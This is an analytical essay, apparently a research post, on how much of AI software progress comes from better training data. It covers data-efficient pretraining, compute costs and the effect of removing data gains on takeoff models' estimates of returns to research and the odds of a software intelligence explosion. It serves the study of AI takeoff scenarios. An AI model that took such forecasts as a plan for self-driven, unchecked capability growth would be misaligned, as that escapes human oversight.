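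Other methods make memorisation harder by changing the text at each pass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tried predicting text from right to left and predicting tokens further ahead, and reports that such changes make hundreds of passes productive.

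Xu and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent data saving. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, had seemed to learn more from scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues found the same advantage with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. The advantage disappeared when both used strong weight decay, with losses of 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one.

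Multiplying the savings in the table would count the gain from strong weight decay twice, because Kim and colleagues' 5.17× already includes it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies another use for spare compute, an extra phase of training before ordinary pretraining, and treats it as an alternative to heavy regularization and ensembling once natural text has run out. The main doubt about all these methods is whether they work at scale. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and project from fitted curves that their savings persist with more text, but the effective stock is nearly 200,000 times larger than that. If the full 5.17× saving held at that scale, it would postpone exhaustion by less than two years at the 2.4× growth rate.

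### The price in compute

Data-efficient training takes a great deal of compute. The eight-model Slowrun ensemble made 256 passes over 100 million tokens with 1.8 billion parameters, which by the usual formula comes to

$$6 \times 1.8 \times 10^{9} \times 2.56 \times 10^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

The ensemble matched a reference model trained on a billion tokens. The largest reference model has about 918 million parameters, so one pass over a billion tokens would have taken at most 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The ensemble used a tenth as much text but at least 50 times as much compute. The true ratio of compute is higher, because the ensemble's models run some of their layers five times during half of the training, which this estimate ignores.

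Better methods are reducing the compute needed. q0 matched the eight-model ensemble after about 56 passes instead of 256, which is 4.6 times fewer. The compute saving is probably nearer 3×, since q0 repeats layers throughout training and also has to run the earlier copy that acts as teacher. Going from 256 passes to 960 took nearly four times the compute and raised the data saving only from 12× to 12.9×. Masked training also needs extra compute, though less of it, because it processes each passage twice. Xu and colleagues explicitly present it as a way to save data by using more compute.

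The Slowrun ensemble has a compute multiplier of at most 0.02 relative to training on fresh text, under the definition used for software progress. Weight decay and ensembling are part of the model recipe, so a developer who adopted them would lower the measured model multiplier. The data share would then appear to rise even though the corpus had not improved.

Once fresh text has run out, the alternative to the data-efficient method is the ordinary recipe on repeated text, which overfits and may never reach the same loss at any amount of compute. If it never does, the data-efficient method's multiplier is infinite or undefined. An estimate of software progress from a period of scarce text therefore has to specify how much distinct text the baseline could use. Otherwise, the same method will count as a large step backwards in a study that gives the baseline ample fresh text and as a breakthrough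 in one that makes it repeat text.

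## Putting the data share into a forecast of software progress

Forecasters usually carry software progress forward at a single yearly rate. A data share lets them replace that rate with two, one for data and one for everything else, which can then change separately. If software progress multiplies training efficiency by G a year and the data share is s, the two rates are

$$G_{\text{data}} = G^{\,s}, \qquad G_{\text{rest}} = G^{\,1-s}$$

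Suppose G is 3 and s is two thirds, close to the 66% from Patel and Han's crossed experiment. Data then contributes a factor of 2.08 a year, and everything else contributes 1.44. As long as both continue, the forecast doesn't change. If only the data gains stopped, the compute needed for a given level of ability would halve every 23 months instead of every 7.6 months. Over five years, efficiency would rise 6.2× instead of 243×.

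Data gains could also fade gradually. If data contributed half as many doublings each year as the year before, the five-year total would be about 26×.

### From a growth rate to r

The split matters most in takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If the feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

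The returns to software research, r, show which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. With steady growth,

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of cumulative research input}}$$

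Once AI does all the research, research labour grows at the same rate as software. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the doubling time stays constant. Eth and Davidson start from a first doubling of one month. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, so progress slows, although software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

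Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a fuller simulation. It begins when a company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute fixed from then on. At the median settings, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast as in recent years. Each later doubling takes

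$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the previous one. The median value of p is 0.3, which allows for the limited benefit of adding researchers in parallel and for the compute that experiments need. The simulation also lowers r steadily as software approaches its physical limits.

The median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition and adjust it in steps:

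| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also allow more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate of r. The adjustments depend heavily on judgement, and Davidson and Houlden describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

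### How the models treat data

Eth and Davidson count more data of the same kind as computing power and better data as software, which matches the distinction in C = 6ND. Davidson and Houlden also include data in software, but they do not model a synthetic corpus separately from a new algorithm. They acknowledge that their forecast may be too aggressive because developers may have to spend a lot of compute making high-quality data, which was not necessary in the past.

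In Davidson and Houlden's model, data also affects how far software can improve. To estimate this limit, they ask how much more efficiently a human expert could learn. They allow a factor of 3 to 10 for spending more time on relevant material and a factor of 3 to 300 for better material. Together these account for roughly one to three and a half of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement they think possible. A modeller who expects data gains to end should therefore lower this limit as well as r.

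AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Because it ties data progress to algorithmic progress, it can't represent data gains stopping while other gains continue. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks it omits. He doesn't say how much of the shift is due to data, but he guesses that modelling data bottlenecks would lengthen timelines only a bit.

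*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, describes software efficiency S with the equation

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

Here I is spending on software research, θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures the benefit of extra spending. The ratio λ/φ corresponds to r. The model has no separate term for data, so any past gains from data would be part of the trend in S, but a shortage of good text can't slow the progress it forecasts. The paper lists this as a limitation that could make forecasts of automation too optimistic.

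### Recalculating r without data gains

Removing data gains takes the fraction s out of the growth rate of software. With research input unchanged,

$$r_{\text{rest}} = (1 - s)\, r$$

Removing a data share of two thirds lowers an r of 1.2 to 0.4. Software growing 3× a year doubles 1.58 times a year, so an r of 1.2 implies that cumulative research input doubles 1.32 times a year. Without data gains, software doubles 0.53 times a year for the same growth in research, which gives an r of 0.53 / 1.32, or 0.4.

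The next table varies the data share. Its last column applies the same reduction to Davidson and Houlden's whole range for r, which they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Data share | Yearly progress without data gains | Doubling time | r, if it was 1.2 | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0× | 7.6 months | 1.2 | 58% |
| 25% | 2.3× | 10 months | 0.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.7× | 15 months | 0.6 | 27% |
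| 67% | 1.44× | 23 months | 0.4 | 8% |
| 85% | 1.2× | 50 months | 0.2 | 0% |

If r is 1.2, losing the gains from data brings it below 1 when the data share is more than 17%. But the range for r is so wide that even a data share of two thirds doesn't completely rule out an explosion.

At Davidson and Houlden's median settings, their equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, equivalent to a little over three years of recent AI progress from software and compute together. Without data gains, r starts at 0.4 and the first doubling also takes three times as long, so the same equations give only about 5 doublings, or roughly seven months of recent progress. The lower estimate assumes that the data share applies to their broad measure of software, which includes post-training.

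Data gains could also continue at a different pace. Let f be the number of data doublings that each doubling of research now produces, relative to the past. Then

$$r_{\text{new}} = r\,(1 - s + s f)$$

| Data gains per doubling of research | Data share of one third | Data share of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1× a year, r = 0.8 | 1.4× a year, r = 0.4 |
| Half as large | 2.5× a year, r = 1.0 | 2.1× a year, r = 0.8 |
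| Unchanged | 3.0× a year, r = 1.2 | 3.0× a year, r = 1.2 |
| Twice as large | 4.3× a year, r = 1.6 | 6.2× a year, r = 2.0 |

The yearly rates assume that research input keeps growing as before. A large data share makes the forecast more sensitive to future data gains in both directions, so it isn't in itself a reason to expect slow progress. With a share of two thirds, data gains have to stay at three quarters of their past size for r to remain at 1.

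### Testing the assumptions

The crossed experiment measured the data share at 10^19 FLOP, and the largest runs use tens of millions of times more compute. If the data multiplier shrank with scale as in the earlier illustration, the share at 10^26 FLOP would be 26%. Losing the gains from better data would then lower r from 1.2 to 0.89 rather than to 0.4.

The experiment also explains only part of the 3× a year, because it found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or 41% of the 3× on a logarithmic scale. Applying a data share of two thirds to the whole 3× means assuming that the other 59% divides in the same way. The data share of the 3× would be 27% if that remainder came entirely from recipes and 86% if it came entirely from data. This range is much wider than the experiment's error bars and better reflects how little anyone knows about the frontier.

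The r of 1.2 starts from an estimate for image recognition. Researchers commonly train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, so better data probably contributed less to that estimate than to estimates for language models. Multiplying 1.2 by one third, which gives 0.4, may therefore remove data gains that were never included, although the later adjustments for capability and post-training could include some. Multiplying by one third is most suitable when a modeller has estimated r from language-model progress.

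Nobody has worked out how past research effort was split between data and recipes, either. If both kinds of effort grew at the same rate, the split doesn't affect the calculation, because r depends on growth rates and not on the size of each team. But if developers moved steadily towards data work, so that recipe research grew only half as fast as the total, recipes would have an r of 0.8, twice the simple estimate. Data researchers could also switch to recipes once data gains ran out. This one-time move would speed up recipe work for a while, but it would not permanently change how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

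Post-training can make the loss of pretraining data gains less serious. Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI is that software progress is 10× a year with post-training included. If pretraining contributes a factor of 3, post-training contributes the remaining factor of 3.3, close to an informal Anthropic estimate of 3×. Ending the data gains in pretraining would reduce the total from 10× to 4.8× a year and lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.3. If r were 1.2 with all gains included, it would drop to about 0.8. However, post-training depends on its own data, such as expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning environments, and no experiment has separated out that data's contribution.

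### Whether data bottlenecks would prevent an explosion

Forethought gives the fullest answer to these worries in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. It concedes that data could delay the automation of AI research, because developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. The essay's main argument is about what happens once AI research is automated.

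A common objection to forecasts of an explosion in AI progress is that past progress has depended on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Forethought replies that these forecasts extrapolate efficiency, meaning the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers need to run more and more experiments, but they can use the same data in each one. This is a good answer to a shortage of text, but it doesn't help if much of the measured efficiency came from improving the text, which Forethought accepts is quite plausible.

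The essay therefore treats data quality as a separate problem. So far, developers have raised it by drawing on what people already know or have built. Once AI exceeds the best human work, it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, since checking an answer is easier than finding one. Data in many areas is already close to the level of top human work, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the extra difficulty may be small.

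Forethought then argues that the extra difficulty would slow every step but would not prevent acceleration. Suppose AI would have taken 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If better data takes more work at both stages, the steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both are 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

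A further objection is that AI will understand its own inventions poorly. Current models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, and a newly invented technique would have none of these. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next training run wouldn't fix it, because models need to see a concept used in many different contexts. AI that matched human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall behind them on new ones.

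Forethought thinks AI companies can overcome this by generating a broad set of examples, improving how models learn from context, or finding algorithms that learn from less data. Because every new technique would arrive without a human-written corpus, it again expects this to delay progress but not slow it permanently. The delay would disappear once models could learn new concepts well from few examples.

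The last objection is that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job in the rest of the economy. Forethought answers that an intelligence explosion inside a data centre would produce algorithms that learn at least as efficiently as people. It distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both games. The Transformer was first used for text and later worked for images and sound. Developers could also test a new learning method on very different digital tasks before relying on it in physical ones.

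If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share such records because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to buy access, or to train a model that only the company supplying the data may use. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This is the least secure part of the argument because Forethought itself lists obstacles including distrust, employee resistance and legal delays.

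Overall, Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate seems to conflict with the fall in r from 1.2 to 0.4 because the two calculations make different assumptions. If every doubling of data quality takes 1.5 times as much research as it otherwise would, r stays the same, because the difficulty of each doubling relative to the last is unchanged. If data quality stops improving, r falls. If the research needed grows faster from one doubling to the next than it used to, r also falls, but by less.

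Forethought gives good reasons to think that data can improve beyond the human level, but it doesn't measure how quickly those improvements would become harder. Its claim that progress would still accelerate also depends on an earlier estimate of r, made while developers could draw on human knowledge. If easy gains from that knowledge inflated the estimate, r could be below 1 from the start.

The essay also mentions a more favourable possibility, that data quality is already getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level. Recent rates of progress would then include this slowdown, and r could rise once AI passes that level and the slowdown ends. Forethought considers this less likely, because extracting existing knowledge seems quite different from creating better data from scratch.

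A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a stronger challenge, arguing that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn from examples about as efficiently as people do before progress can accelerate without more compute. If so, an explosion could not start without the algorithm that Forethought expects it to produce. Forethought counters that AI can match human researchers through speed, numbers and knowledge while still learning less efficiently. Who is right depends on how much speed and numbers can make up for weak judgement, and the data share is irrelevant to that question.

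### Data gains when compute is fixed

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a reason why a large data share might make an explosion more likely. Many recipe gains grow with training compute, so progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but data gains may depend less on compute. Ho suggests that developers might set off an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, though he doesn't know how far this could go and notes that data improvements may depend on scale too.

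Davidson and Houlden's adjustments can show how much this might matter. They multiply r by 9/16 because the scale of the hardware stops growing. If that reduction applied only to the recipe third of progress, r before the final adjustment would be

$$3 \times \left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{9}{16}\right) \approx 2.6$$

instead of 1.7. Reducing it by the same proportion as they do for ideas becoming harder to find gives about 1.8, compared with their 1.2. So a data share of two thirds could raise r by half if data gains continued regardless of compute, or lower it by two thirds if they stopped.

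Ho also thinks many estimates of r assume software progress that is too slow. Raising the assumed rate from 3× to 10× a year multiplies the logarithmic growth rate by 2.1, which would raise an r of 1.2 to 2.5 if research input stayed the same. Removing a data share of two thirds would then lower r to 0.84. After weighing faster progress against the compute bottleneck, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he used to, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

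Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate the compute bottleneck more directly. They calculate that a projected gain of 21,400× would have been only 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the Transformer, so the estimate depends heavily on one invention. These figures concern pretraining loss and leave out data.

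The notes contain opposite conclusions about future progress. If past progress needed growing compute, progress at fixed compute should be slower than the historical trend. But larger computers may make new kinds of algorithm worth using, and an explosion that began at 10^32 FLOP might include many improvements that don't work at 10^27. Past rates would then be a poor guide, since future progress could be slower or faster.

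Automated researchers could also speed up data gains. Ryan Greenblatt's remark about trial-and-error work on corpora suggests that AI agents could do this work without much research taste. The work also needs little compute. One per cent of the compute for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run is enough for 500,000 trials of 10^19 FLOP each. But the corpus that does best in small trials may not be the best for a large run, and agents that choose text by benchmark score may overfit to the benchmark. Automation could also use up the gains from existing web text sooner.

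Patel and Han therefore see synthetic data as a crucial unknown. If it can't extend a corpus without hurting performance, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think this will happen. The measured benefits of rewritten text make a complete stall less likely, although much of that work used an existing model to write the text. Greenblatt's remark and this warning could both be right if data improves rapidly for a while and then slows down.

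### Rules for a modeller

A forecast should separate recipe gains from at least three kinds of data gain: better selection of existing text, newly generated text, and data for post-training. It should cap the gains from selection. For generated text, it should include the compute needed to produce the text and the rate at which further gains become harder. Post-training data should have its own growth rate, because a data share measured in pretraining is weak evidence about post-training.

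A reasonable range for data's share of the total pretraining gain is 25% to 85%, with most of the weight between 40% and 70%. A modeller should also vary the size of future data gains, from none to twice the past amount for each doubling of research input, and report results for several combinations of the two. An average would hide the difference between a large data share whose gains continue and one whose gains run out. Research input should also be given a range, at least until someone measures how much of it went into data.

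Several mistakes would count the same effect twice:

- Extra tokens already appear in training compute. Only an improvement in the value of each token belongs in the data multiplier.
- Compute for teachers and rewriting models has to come out of the budget. If generating text takes a quarter of a fixed budget, a data multiplier of 2 is worth only 1.5.
- Benchmark targeting inflates both the data gain and total software progress. In the opening example, if only 1.5× of the 2.08× yearly data gain carries over to other tasks, total progress falls to 2.2× and the data share to 53%.
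- Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed hardware scale. Their factor of 9/16 is almost the same as the ratio of 7 months to 13 in Forethought's notes, so a modeller should not halve r again.
- Faster testing by AI agents increases research input. It should raise r only if each doubling of research also produces more doublings of software.
- Lifland's later median already includes some allowance for data bottlenecks. A modeller who adds data explicitly should start from the model's original output.
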